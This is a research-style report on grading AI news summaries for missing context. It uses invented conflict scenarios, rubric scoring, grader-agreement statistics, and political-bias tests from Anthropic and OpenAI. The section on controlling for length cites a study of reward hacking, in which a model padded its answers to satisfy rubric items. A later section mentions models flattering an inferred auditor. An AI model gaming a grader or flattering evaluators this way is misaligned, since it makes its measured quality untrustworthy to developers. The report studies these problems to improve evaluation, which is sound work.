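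The motives OmiGraph suggests also need caution, because its instructions describe omissions as intentional. One genuine post announced that a power company in Nanjing had inspected its lines. OmiGraph flagged the post for not mentioning tight power supplies in parts of southern China, and suggested that the motive was to avoid worrying people. There is no obvious need for a local notice about an inspection to discuss power shortages elsewhere. For an assistant, it only matters whether the missing fact would change a reader's beliefs, so a developer could drop the motives.

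The search for similar articles can also fail. For a post about crowds at a Beijing hospital, it returned a story about 51 people in a six-seat van, perhaps because both texts mentioned a movie. The three-day limit excludes older background unless recent reports repeat it. For example, when Rai asked about the Bayesian, the diver had died almost a month earlier.

A better search won't find a fact that every outlet omits. Comparing American newspapers before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, would probably not have revealed that they were neglecting negotiation as an option. Foreign newspapers might have helped, but only if they gathered their information independently.

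### Does the missing fact matter?

Comparing a summary with a longer text will turn up many missing facts, and software has to work out which ones matter. Research on half-truths addresses this problem more directly. *Beware of deception* (2023), an early paper on the subject, gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an e-census. The claim leaves out that the government will provide the gadgets, so readers may think they have to buy them.

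Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, developed a test for such facts. Their example is a politician who says that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years, which shows that the government's policies are working. The test has four steps:

1. **Sort the evidence.** The claim includes the unemployment rate. It leaves out that most new jobs were part-time or gig work, that many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed, and that hospitality and retail had grown strongly.
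2. **Infer the message.** Readers are supposed to conclude that the economy is doing well because of the government.
3. **List what the message assumes.** It might assume, for instance, that the new jobs are secure and that the figures count everyone who wants work.
4. **Suppose each assumption is false.** If the message becomes less believable, the omitted facts about that assumption are critical.

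The facts about part-time jobs and discouraged workers are critical. The growth in hospitality and retail is real and relevant, but not critical. The climate answer implies that climate change played a part in one disaster in nine. That assumes scientists examined all 219 disasters, so the omitted figure of 29 is critical.

Tang and colleagues tried this on 2,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They added their test to an existing fact-checking program, which then found 67% of the half-true claims instead of 38%. About 55% of its half-true verdicts were correct, much the same as before. Without the fourth step, the program did about as well on half-true claims but raised more false alarms, which suggests that checking each assumption is worthwhile.

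This experiment took its evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, with the verdicts removed. A journalist had already found the missing facts, so the program only had to pick out which ones mattered. It would have no such article to work from on the first evening of a breaking event.

The program can also misidentify the message. It interpreted the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" to mean that Barack Obama's policies were to blame, and added that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush. That interpretation is reasonable, but some readers might see only a complaint about bills. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be vague or carry several messages. An assistant has an advantage here, because the user's question shows which conclusion they are likely to draw.

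### The questions a newcomer would ask

Background is often easier to find by starting from what a reader would want to know. Pratapa, Small and Dreyer (2023), in *Background Summarization of Event Timelines*, introduced a score for this purpose. A model reads the latest news about an event and writes five questions that a newcomer might have. It then tries to answer them using only a background summary. The score is the share that it can answer:

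Background Utility Score = questions answered ÷ questions asked

For a report on the slow recovery of the Bayesian, a newcomer might ask what the Bayesian is, when it sank, and why the work is taking so long. A summary that answers only the first two questions scores 67%. It has left out a diver's death, which helps explain the delay.

Pratapa and colleagues tested the score on 14 major events from 2005 to 2014, including the Haitian earthquake and the war in Libya. Three professional writers wrote a background summary for each new development. When ordinary readers compared 1,000 of these with summaries by two language models, they tended to prefer the human ones and called them more complete.

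The results depended on which model did the scoring. When GPT-3.5 did it, human summaries scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5's own, partly because the model invented answers that weren't in the text and so missed what the summaries had left out. GPT-4 was better at declining to answer, and its results were closer to readers' preferences.

People also differed in the questions they asked, and some of the questions weren't about background. The professional writers' background summaries shared far fewer words with one another than their rewrites of the news updates did. Some of this variation is only in wording, but there is probably no single correct list of questions for every reader.

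Pratapa and colleagues wrote background from existing timelines and suggested using news articles directly, since an event that seemed minor at the time may matter later. *TIM* (2025) does this by prompting a model to find related events in earlier articles and write a background story from them. But the prompt specifies "all the details of each event", so it is little help in choosing what to put in a short answer.

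### Expert questions about news articles

A larger test shows how hard it is to choose the right questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes a competition on 30 news articles, most of them about controversial subjects. For each article, systems had to propose ten questions that a careful reader should investigate and write a background report of up to 250 words. Three assessors researched each article, sometimes for hours, and decided what a reader should know. The organisers then scored the systems on how much of this they covered, giving more weight to the essential questions.

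Perplexity's Deep Research tool produced the best set of questions, which scored 0.354 out of 1. ChatGPT's equivalent scored 0.231, and the best report scored 0.230. Contradictions were rare, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems' main problem was focus rather than factual errors. The systems wrote accurate reports about things the assessors considered less important.

The scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Assessors could use the whole web, while the reports had to cite a fixed collection of web pages that may not have contained every answer. The organisers also removed questions that combined two subjects, even when those questions overlapped with what the assessors wanted.

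The assessors' choices are debatable too. The organisers' sample list covers an opinion piece about wildfires in Canada, which claimed that the number of fires had fallen since 1980. One question rated essential is whether this is accurate. The answer is that there are fewer fires but they burn a larger area, so anyone who reads only the claim would probably be misled. However, "What is the Environmental Protection Agency?" is also rated essential, and many American readers wouldn't need to ask that.

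The competition was about whether to trust an article, so its questions often concern the author or publisher. An assistant that explains an event needs different questions. To understand the explosion at the grain terminal in Sarn, readers need to know who controls the port more than who owns the newspaper that reported the explosion.

The deeper problem with this approach is that people ask about the gaps they notice. The climate answer looks complete, so simulated newcomers might not notice that the figure of 29 is missing, just as real readers wouldn't. Asking questions therefore works better for finding missing background than missing caveats, unless a developer adds standard questions such as "How many cases did the researchers examine?"

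### Combining the methods

The methods would probably catch different omissions in the examples from earlier sections. The entries below are predictions, not test results.

| What the answer left out | Simulated readers | Other reports | Newcomer's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists studied only 29 of the 219 disasters | Likely, because the cited article gives the number | Possible | Unlikely, because the answer looks complete |
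| A diver's death delayed the recovery of the Bayesian | Only if the source mentions it | Only if recent reports repeat it | Likely, from "Why is it taking so long?" |
| Economists refuted the White House's account of its tariffs | Only if the source mentions them | Likely | Possible, from "Do economists agree?" |
| No independent investigator has reported examining fragments from al-Ahli | Only if the source mentions it | Unlikely, if no outlet points it out | Possible, from "What weapon was it?" |

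Running all three methods would catch more omissions but also raise more false alarms. If each method wrongly flagged 16% of good answers and the methods' mistakes were unrelated, about 41% of good answers would get at least one warning (1 − 0.84³). An assistant that responded to every warning would write long, cluttered answers.

A better design would treat each warning as a suggestion. The software would name the missing fact, find a source for it, and then use a version of Tang's test to check whether the fact would change what a reader concludes about the question they asked. If not, the assistant would leave it out. The developer should use a different model for this check where possible, because a model is likely to accept its own mistakes.

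Sometimes the software finds a good question that no document answers, such as "Who has confirmed the cause?" on the evening of the al-Ahli explosion. If the search was thorough, the assistant can include the lack of an answer as a caveat.

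## How can the context in a summary be graded?

Graders can score context by checking a summary against a list of facts that experts chose in advance. Language models can do much of this checking if they have the list, but without it they often fail to detect omissions. The score also has to account for length, because otherwise the longest summary usually scores highest.

### Making a rubric for one event

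A fair rubric depends only on what an assistant could have found when the user asked. For the explosion at the grain terminal in Sarn, a developer would save the articles and official statements from the first six hours and show the experts nothing newer. If inspectors find missile fragments the next day, a summary from the first evening shouldn't lose points for leaving them out. Nor should a summary that stated Ardia's accusation as fact gain points for turning out to be right.

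The experts could then work in four steps:

1. **List the items.** Working separately, each expert lists the facts a summary might need and the mistakes it might make. Each item should be specific enough for a grader to answer yes or no.
2. **Sort them.** An item is *vital* if readers would be misled without it, *useful* if it helps them understand the event, and *harmful* if it would give them a false belief.
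3. **Weight them.** Vital items earn the most points, and harmful items lose points.
4. **Test the rubric.** A blank answer should score zero and a good answer should get close to full marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran both checks before comparing AI graders on exam answers.

DRAGUN, the competition on background reports described earlier, used a similar process. Three assessors each listed questions about an article, and one of them merged the lists. The guidelines from Zhang and colleagues suggested that a question on all three lists was very likely essential, while a question on only one was probably just nice to know. But several experts can miss the same important fact. If only one of three journalists had noticed that scientists studied just 29 of the 219 weather disasters, the rule would have given the most important fact the lowest weight, although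 the assessor who merged the lists could overrule it.

Opinions about a news outlet can also affect which facts people consider important, so Jaradat and colleagues hid the outlets' names from the people who judged the statements in their study.

Medical research suggests that it is risky to use a good article, or an expert's own summary, as the answer key, though doing so could save a developer time. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the two collections they used, over half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

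DRAGUN's assessors searched the live web for information about articles published years earlier, so their rubrics could include evidence that appeared after the articles did. The sample rubric in their guidelines, for an article from June 2023, includes the results of a study from 2024. Such a rubric makes sense for someone reading the article today, but it would be unfair to an assistant that had answered in June 2023.

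### Scoring two summaries

Here is a possible rubric for the question "What happened at the Sarn grain terminal?"

| Item | Kind | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ardia says a Belmari missile hit the terminal | Vital | 4 |
| Belmar denies this and blames ammunition that Ardia had stored there | Vital | 4 |
| Nobody has independently established the cause | Vital | 4 |
| A hospital that Ardia runs reports 14 dead and 40 injured | Vital | 4 |
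| Ardia's army took the port from Belmar two years ago | Useful | 2 |
| Independent journalists and inspectors have not reached the terminal or the hospital | Useful | 2 |
| The summary states either side's explanation as fact | Harmful | −8 |
| The summary mentions last month's strike | Harmful | −2 |

An incomplete item earns half its points. The maximum is 20, so the formula is:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ 20

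The first summary is short and selective:

> Ardia says a Belmari missile hit the grain terminal in Sarn about six hours ago. A hospital in the port reports 14 people dead and 40 injured. Workers at the terminal went on strike last month.

The summary earns four points for Ardia's claim but only two for the casualties, because it doesn't mention that Ardia runs the hospital. It loses two points for the strike. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 20 = 20%, although every sentence in it is true.

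The second summary is long and full of hedges:

> Details are still emerging, and early reports of such events often change, so please treat what follows with caution. An explosion appears to have damaged part of a grain terminal in the port of Sarn about six hours ago. The terminal handles a third of the region's grain exports, and its workers went on strike last month, although it is unclear whether this is relevant. Grain dust can also explode without any attack. Ardia, whose army took the port from Belmar two years ago, says a Belmari missile hit the terminal. Belmar, which still claims the port, denies this and says ammunition Ardia had stored there blew up. Both governments have issued false denials about earlier attacks. A hospital that Ardia runs reports 14 people dead and 40 injured, although these figures may change. Neither government has published evidence, independent journalists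 and inspectors have not yet reached the terminal or the hospital, and nobody has independently established the cause. The situation could change, so consider checking several reliable sources.

This summary includes every vital and useful item and loses only 2 points, for the strike, so it scores (20 − 2) ÷ 20 = 90%. The vague opening warning adds no points. The 105-word summary from earlier in the report scores 100%.

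The long summary should score further behind. Readers get through 76 words before they learn who blames whom, and many would stop before the caveat about the cause. The experts could fix part of this by giving only half the points for a caveat that comes after the accusations, which would lower the score to 80%, but this wouldn't account for the summary's length.

The weights are also debatable. Someone who thought the history of the port was vital could give it four points, and the short summary would then score 4 ÷ 22 ≈ 18%. Small changes like this seldom affect which of two summaries ranks higher unless their scores are close.

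### Rubrics that researchers already use

The idea of scoring answers by their essential facts is more than 20 years old. It comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003, NIST's assessors began to list the "nuggets" that an answer might contain. A nugget is a fact specific enough for an assessor to decide whether the answer includes it. *Vital* nuggets have to appear in a good answer, while *okay* nuggets are worth having but not essential. The main score today ignores the okay ones:

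strict vital score = vital nuggets fully included ÷ all vital nuggets

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) found that assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question, or about an hour to edit a list drafted by a model. The model tended to label more facts as vital than the assessors did. The organisers of TREC's track on multilingual news reports planned a separate task for 2026 in which systems name the questions a report should answer (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

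Even good systems leave out most vital nuggets. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which systems wrote answers of up to 400 words to broad questions, such as how sport affects society. The best of the systems that assessors checked by hand scored 0.39. But nugget scores don't penalize harmful content, so an incomplete answer and a misleading one can get the same score.

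DRAGUN is closer to what a news assistant needs. Its rubrics have 236 questions with 551 short answers, and each question is worth four, two or one points. A report earns full credit for an answer it supports, half for one it partly supports, and none for one it contradicts or leaves out. A question's score is the average credit across its answers, multiplied by the question's points.

The guidelines include a one-sentence practice report about the article on Canadian wildfires. The report mentions that the article's author rejects the scientific consensus on climate change. That is one of three answers to a four-point question about the author, so it earns 4 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3 points. The whole rubric is worth 28 points, so the report scores about 0.05. The winning average of 0.230 would be about 6.4 points on this rubric.

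The other two answers to that question are that the author founded a blog and that he has financial ties to oil companies. They count equally, although the oil money would probably change more readers' minds. A rubric for news should therefore weight each fact as well as each question. DRAGUN also records contradictions in a separate score instead of subtracting them. This made little difference because contradictions were so rare.

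OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) shows that experts can write rubrics on a much larger scale. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The survey warns that good average scores can hide dangerous failures. Worst-case performance was about a third lower, and models were still unreliable at seeking missing context. An average over many news questions could hide poor answers about breaking events, so developers should report scores for breaking events separately.

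News rubrics can also go out of date quickly, a problem medical ones mostly don't have. The facts about an explosion may change within hours, and an assistant that searches the live web will find articles the experts never saw. To reuse a rubric later, the developer has to make the assistant search only the saved documents.

### How often do graders agree?

Two graders can agree on most answers simply because most answers have nothing wrong with them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

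kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two journalists check 100 answers for missing context. Each flags 14, but only eight answers are on both lists. They agree on those eight and on the 80 that neither flags, or 88% of the answers. If each had flagged 14% at random, they would have agreed on about 76% (0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86). Kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

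Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label is rare and also report *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently. For these two journalists it is 0.84. Both numbers are correct, but a developer who sees only 0.84 could easily miss that each journalist did not flag six of the 14 answers the other considered inadequate.

The same gap appears in real data. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) compared a model judge with DRAGUN's assessors. The judge chose the same label 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.85. But the assessors labelled 86.4% of all rubric answers as missing from the reports, so a judge that always chose "missing" would have matched them about as often.

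There seems to be no published figure for how often journalists agree that an answer lacks context. We can't infer one from the spread between broadcasters in the EBU study, because it may also reflect differences between languages. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) reports a related test in which three annotators decided whether news articles were "slop". Their kappas ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so one pair agreed less often than chance would predict. "Slop" is vaguer than missing context, but "not enough context" could be nearly as vague if graders have no list of items to check.

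The best comparison comes from medicine. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in AI-written hospital summaries. Both considered 71 of them clinically meaningful, and they disagreed about another 70, so they agreed 72% of the time (kappa of roughly 0.45). If journalists disagree as often, a single expert's list of necessary context will include many items that a colleague would drop.

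Clear definitions seem to help graders agree. When two models graded the importance of medical details without written instructions, Fox and colleagues found an agreement (kappa) of 0.18. With a written rubric, it was 0.66, although part of the difference may come from using different models and details. For news, a rubric could define an item as vital only if leaving it out would give readers a false belief about the question asked.

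### Can model judges find omissions?

Model judges are much better at spotting what is wrong in a text than what is missing from it. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of medical notes, in which one note was complete and the other either lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

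Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. Two versions with this instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in one prompt flagged 37% and 6%. The fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed about ten notes. A physician on the research team, who didn't know which method had given which verdict, agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all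 ten.

Even so, the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. The ordinary judges also ran with reasoning turned off to keep costs low, so they might do better with it on. People miss many errors too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of other errors.

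A rubric removes the hardest part of grading, since experts have already listed the facts. Lin tested the effect of this guidance by having six inexpensive AI graders mark the same exam answers with different amounts of it, then measuring the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the graders. This share was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer but no detailed marking criteria, and 0.628 with neither. The graders also gave higher scores without the official answer.

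"The summary states that nobody has established the cause" is a good rubric item, unlike "The summary gives enough context." However, Lin had no human graders to compare with, and exam questions usually have an official answer, which questions about a contested event may lack.

Model judges are more reliable for comparing assistants than for scoring a single answer. Researchers often compare two rankings of the same systems with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when the rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. For DRAGUN's reports, the model judge's mistakes on individual reports largely cancelled out in its ranking of 26 systems. That ranking had a tau of 0.872 with the assessors' ranking, which means the two agreed on about 94% of pairs.

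Pradeep and colleagues found the same pattern with nuggets. They compared the ranking produced when models wrote the nuggets and checked answers against them with the ranking produced when people edited the nuggets and checked the answers. The tau between the two rankings was 0.887 overall, but it averaged only 0.490 for a single question. That average rose to 0.662 when the model checked answers against the nuggets people had edited. People's time is therefore probably better spent editing nuggets than checking answers.

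A developer also has to test each new judge, because judges can differ in strictness. In Pradeep's study, GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. In the following year's track, GPT-4.1 and the assessors checked answers against the same edited nuggets, and GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher scores. The system that the assessors ranked first got a strict vital score of 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1.

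### Controlling for length

A rubric that only rewards facts encourages long answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of the items that required something to be present. In a similar experiment with HealthBench, answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. These are correlations, but a model could plausibly learn to add more text when extra length isn't penalized.

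Some judges also prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by padding some answers with filler and cutting necessary content from others. Three model judges favoured the padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All four usually judged the shortened answers to be worse.

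Grading against a list of specific facts seems to reduce the bias toward longer answers. Lin found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, apparently because they covered more of the required points. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's and earned almost the same average score.

There are several ways to control for length, and they produce very different results for the Sarn summaries:

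| Scoring rule | Short (36 words) | Long (172 words) | Earlier summary (105 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned, no penalties | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalties for harmful items | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Also one point off for each empty sentence | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Penalties for harmful items, only the first 120 words count | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Points per 100 words, after penalties for harmful items | 11 | 10 | 19 |

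Scoring per word puts the short summary slightly ahead of the long one, even though the short one leaves out Belmar's account. It also gives the absurd result that the six-word answer "Nobody has independently established the cause" beats all three summaries, with four points, or 67 per 100 words.

Penalising irrelevant information avoids this. TREC already instructs model judges to do so when they grade retrieved passages. On its five-level scale, a passage loses one level for some irrelevant information and two for a lot. Applying the rule to answers requires a grader who can recognise irrelevance, which isn't always clear-cut. For example, the third row of the table treats the long summary's sentence about grain dust as empty, but that is debatable.

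A word budget is simpler and closer to what readers experience. It cuts the long summary's score to 40% because the casualties and the caveat about the cause come after the 120th word. TREC also uses word limits, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports that answers of the same length still differed considerably in how many vital nuggets they contained, which is the difference the grader is meant to measure.

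The best choice is probably to combine a word limit with penalties for harmful items. The assistant should know the limit before it writes, and the limit should depend on the question. The experts could set it by writing the shortest answer they would accept and allowing a little more. For Sarn, a 105-word answer would give a limit of 120. An answer to "How many people died?" might need only 40 words, so with a 120-word limit the assistant could add 80 words of filler without losing a point.

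## How can context be required without favouring a side?

Developers can limit slant by requiring the same kinds of context from every party to a dispute, then checking that the requirements stay the same when the parties trade places. Anthropic and OpenAI have run related tests on American politics, and X decides which notes to show using ratings from people who usually disagree. These methods measure consistency or acceptance, so developers still need evidence to decide which account is true.

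### How slant gets into a rubric

A rubric can favour one side even if every item in it is true and relevant. The rubric for the explosion in Sarn, the port that Ardia controls and Belmar claims, depends on several choices that could have been made differently.

The choice of experts can favour one side. Three journalists who have all worked in Ardia will know its government's arguments well, and may rate Belmar's denial as useful instead of vital. A summary that left out the denial would then lose two points instead of four.

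The list of reliable sources can also favour a side. If Ardia has a free press and Belmar doesn't, the list might contain ten Ardian outlets and no Belmari ones. Even if each choice is sound, the assistant would find Belmar's account only in articles by Ardian reporters, who may leave out Belmar's best evidence.

Which side the background favours depends on how far back it goes. The rubric gives two points for mentioning that Ardia's army took the port from Belmar two years ago. Suppose Belmar had taken it from Ardia 30 years before that. A summary that mentions only one of these conquests makes the country that carried it out look like the aggressor.

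A rubric can also favour one side by requiring caveats only for the other side's claims. A summary loses two points if it gives the death toll without mentioning that Ardia runs the hospital. If Belmar had published its own figure and the rubric didn't require a source for it, readers would have a reason to doubt only Ardia's number.

Even if no selection of facts is neutral, a developer can apply the same rule to both governments.

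### Swapping the parties

A *mirrored test* gives each party the other's role. In the mirrored version of the Sarn story, Belmar controls the port and Ardia claims it. Belmar accuses Ardia of firing a missile, and Ardia blames ammunition that Belmar had stored at the terminal. The developer swaps the names in the question and in every saved document, then asks experts who haven't seen the original to write a rubric. Suppose the two groups award these points:

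| Kind of context | Ardia holds the port | Belmar holds the port |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation | 4 | 4 |
| The denial and the rival explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody has independently established the cause | 4 | 4 |
| The casualties, and who runs the hospital | 4 | 4 |
| Who took the port two years ago | 2 | 4 |
| Journalists and inspectors have not arrived | 2 | 2 |

The two rubrics differ only on the history. One group considered Ardia's conquest useful context, and the other considered Belmar's vital. The difference could be accidental, so the developer should show both rubrics to both groups and ask for a reason. If the only difference between the versions is the country's name, the item should earn the same points in both.

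The assistant needs the same test. Suppose it answers each version 100 times, and mentions who runs the hospital in 62 answers when Ardia runs it and 88 when Belmar does. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points with that many answers, so this 26-point gap probably reflects how the model treats the two names. With only ten answers to each version, a gap that size could easily be luck. The developer should compare each kind of context separately, because a slant towards Ardia on casualties and one towards Belmar on history could cancel out in the total score.

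When the mirrored story swaps the two governments' roles, it must also swap the facts about them. If only Belmar has a record of false denials in the original story, the original summary should mention that record, and the mirrored summary should mention Ardia's. Each summary would include a warning about only one government, but the assistant would pass because it had applied the same rule to both.

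A mirrored test can't detect an omission that occurs in both versions. It can also miss a slant towards a role. An assistant that always starts with the position of whichever government holds the port would treat Ardia and Belmar identically and still favour the occupier. To detect this slant, the developer could keep the names in place and change only who controls the port.

Real countries are harder to swap. If test documents reverse the two sides' roles in the war in Ukraine, they will conflict with what a model learned about the war in training. Invented countries avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the model favours a real country. A developer could put real countries into a small invented incident, but if their records differ, treating them differently may be justified.

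### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests for political bias by mirroring the user's request instead of the event. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic published the test in November 2025, as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against what it called "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025).

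Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model engaged equally well with both prompts (with similar depth and strength of evidence), whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
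| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Two equally one-sided answers can count as even-handed, so a model can score well for even-handedness while seldom mentioning the other side. That is reasonable when the user has asked for a persuasive essay, as in many of these prompts. But someone who asks what happened at a port needs both accounts in the same answer, and a high score doesn't show that the model would give them.

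Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but that doesn't seem to have decided the result. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

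Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, but GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can change the results appreciably, so they may explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5. The test also dealt mainly with American politics and assessed only one answer to each prompt.

Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers could reuse them. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied the grading instructions to several languages, measuring whether models hedged or refused more when asked to argue against a position than for it. It concludes that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. A developer who tests only in English therefore can't assume that the model treats the parties the same way in Hindi or Arabic.

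Another weakness of paired prompts is that each prompt also gives the model a clue about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Test items also need balancing. The same study classified 36 items in the widely used Political Compass Test as right-wing and only 20 as left-wing, so a model that tended to agree with everything would appear to lean right.

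### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A month before Anthropic, OpenAI published a test that comes closer to measuring missing context. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

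- **Invalidating the user:** dismissing their viewpoint beyond disagreement about facts.
- **Escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political language.
- **Personal opinion:** presenting a political view as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one perspective or leaving out others where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side.
- **Unjustified refusal:** declining a political question without a good reason.

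Bias was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Answers showed little bias when questions were neutral and more when they were charged, especially when the charged questions were liberal. The three most common problems were asymmetric coverage, personal opinions and escalation.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

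The test excluded web search, which OpenAI treats as a separate system for finding and choosing sources. The results are therefore a weak guide to news answers, since the choice of sources is one of the main ways slant enters an answer.

The liberal and conservative questions also differ in more than their slant. On immigration, a mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and a mildly conservative one is what the biggest costs of an open border are. Good answers would contain different facts, because the first question is about people's motives and the second is about economic and social effects. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, published a similar objection that adding a slant to a question changes the question.

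### When the facts are not symmetrical

NEPC's post also rejects the idea that covering both sides is unbiased, since nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory. OpenAI's definition partly addresses this objection by requiring several perspectives only where they are "legitimate", but someone then has to decide which perspectives qualify.

Anthropic's test has a similar problem. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", which allows Claude to treat claims differently when the evidence for them differs. But the test's grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. Suppose the test pairs a request for research showing that humans are warming the planet with a request for research showing that the causes are purely natural. An honest model can supply much stronger evidence for the first. To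 make the answers match, it would have to weaken the first or exaggerate the second.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article about the company's test, argues that the measurements have little to do with truth-seeking and mostly train ChatGPT to act less like an opinionated conversation partner. That seems a fair description of most of the test's five categories. A model could avoid personal opinions and charged language and still get the facts wrong, so a developer needs a separate test of accuracy.

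Comparing an answer with two partisan texts doesn't solve the problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge that places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example. The middle of the scale depends on the examples, so replacing the left-wing one with a more extreme text would make the same answer look further to the right.

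Recording what went wrong is more useful. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's work, judges flag "selection bias" separately from loaded framing and moral judgements. An answer has selection bias if it omits one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The flag shows a developer where to look, and a person can then check whether the evidence justifies treating the sides differently.

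Before testing an assistant, developers could also sort questions by whether they depend on values and whether the facts are settled. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on values, so the assistant should treat the main positions with similar care. If it is settled who shelled a monastery, the assistant should give the same answer whichever side the user favours. The cause of the explosion in Sarn is still unsettled, but if inspectors find missile fragments, the developer should change the original rubric and the mirrored one in the same way, so that the evidence counts equally against either government.

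### Bridging on Community Notes

X asks people who usually disagree, rather than experts, to judge what is fair. Users of its Community Notes system write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X once chose notes by majority, which let the larger camp decide. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) studies its switch to *bridging*, which favours notes that people from different camps both find helpful.

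Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Leniency measures how generous a rater is in general, so approval from someone who likes every note counts for less. The program gives similar viewpoint scores to people who rate the same notes in the same way, without using any information about their politics.

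The program multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, so it predicts a higher rating when the two have the same sign and a lower one when they differ. The helpfulness score is what remains after the program accounts for leniency and viewpoint. To appear under a post, a note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

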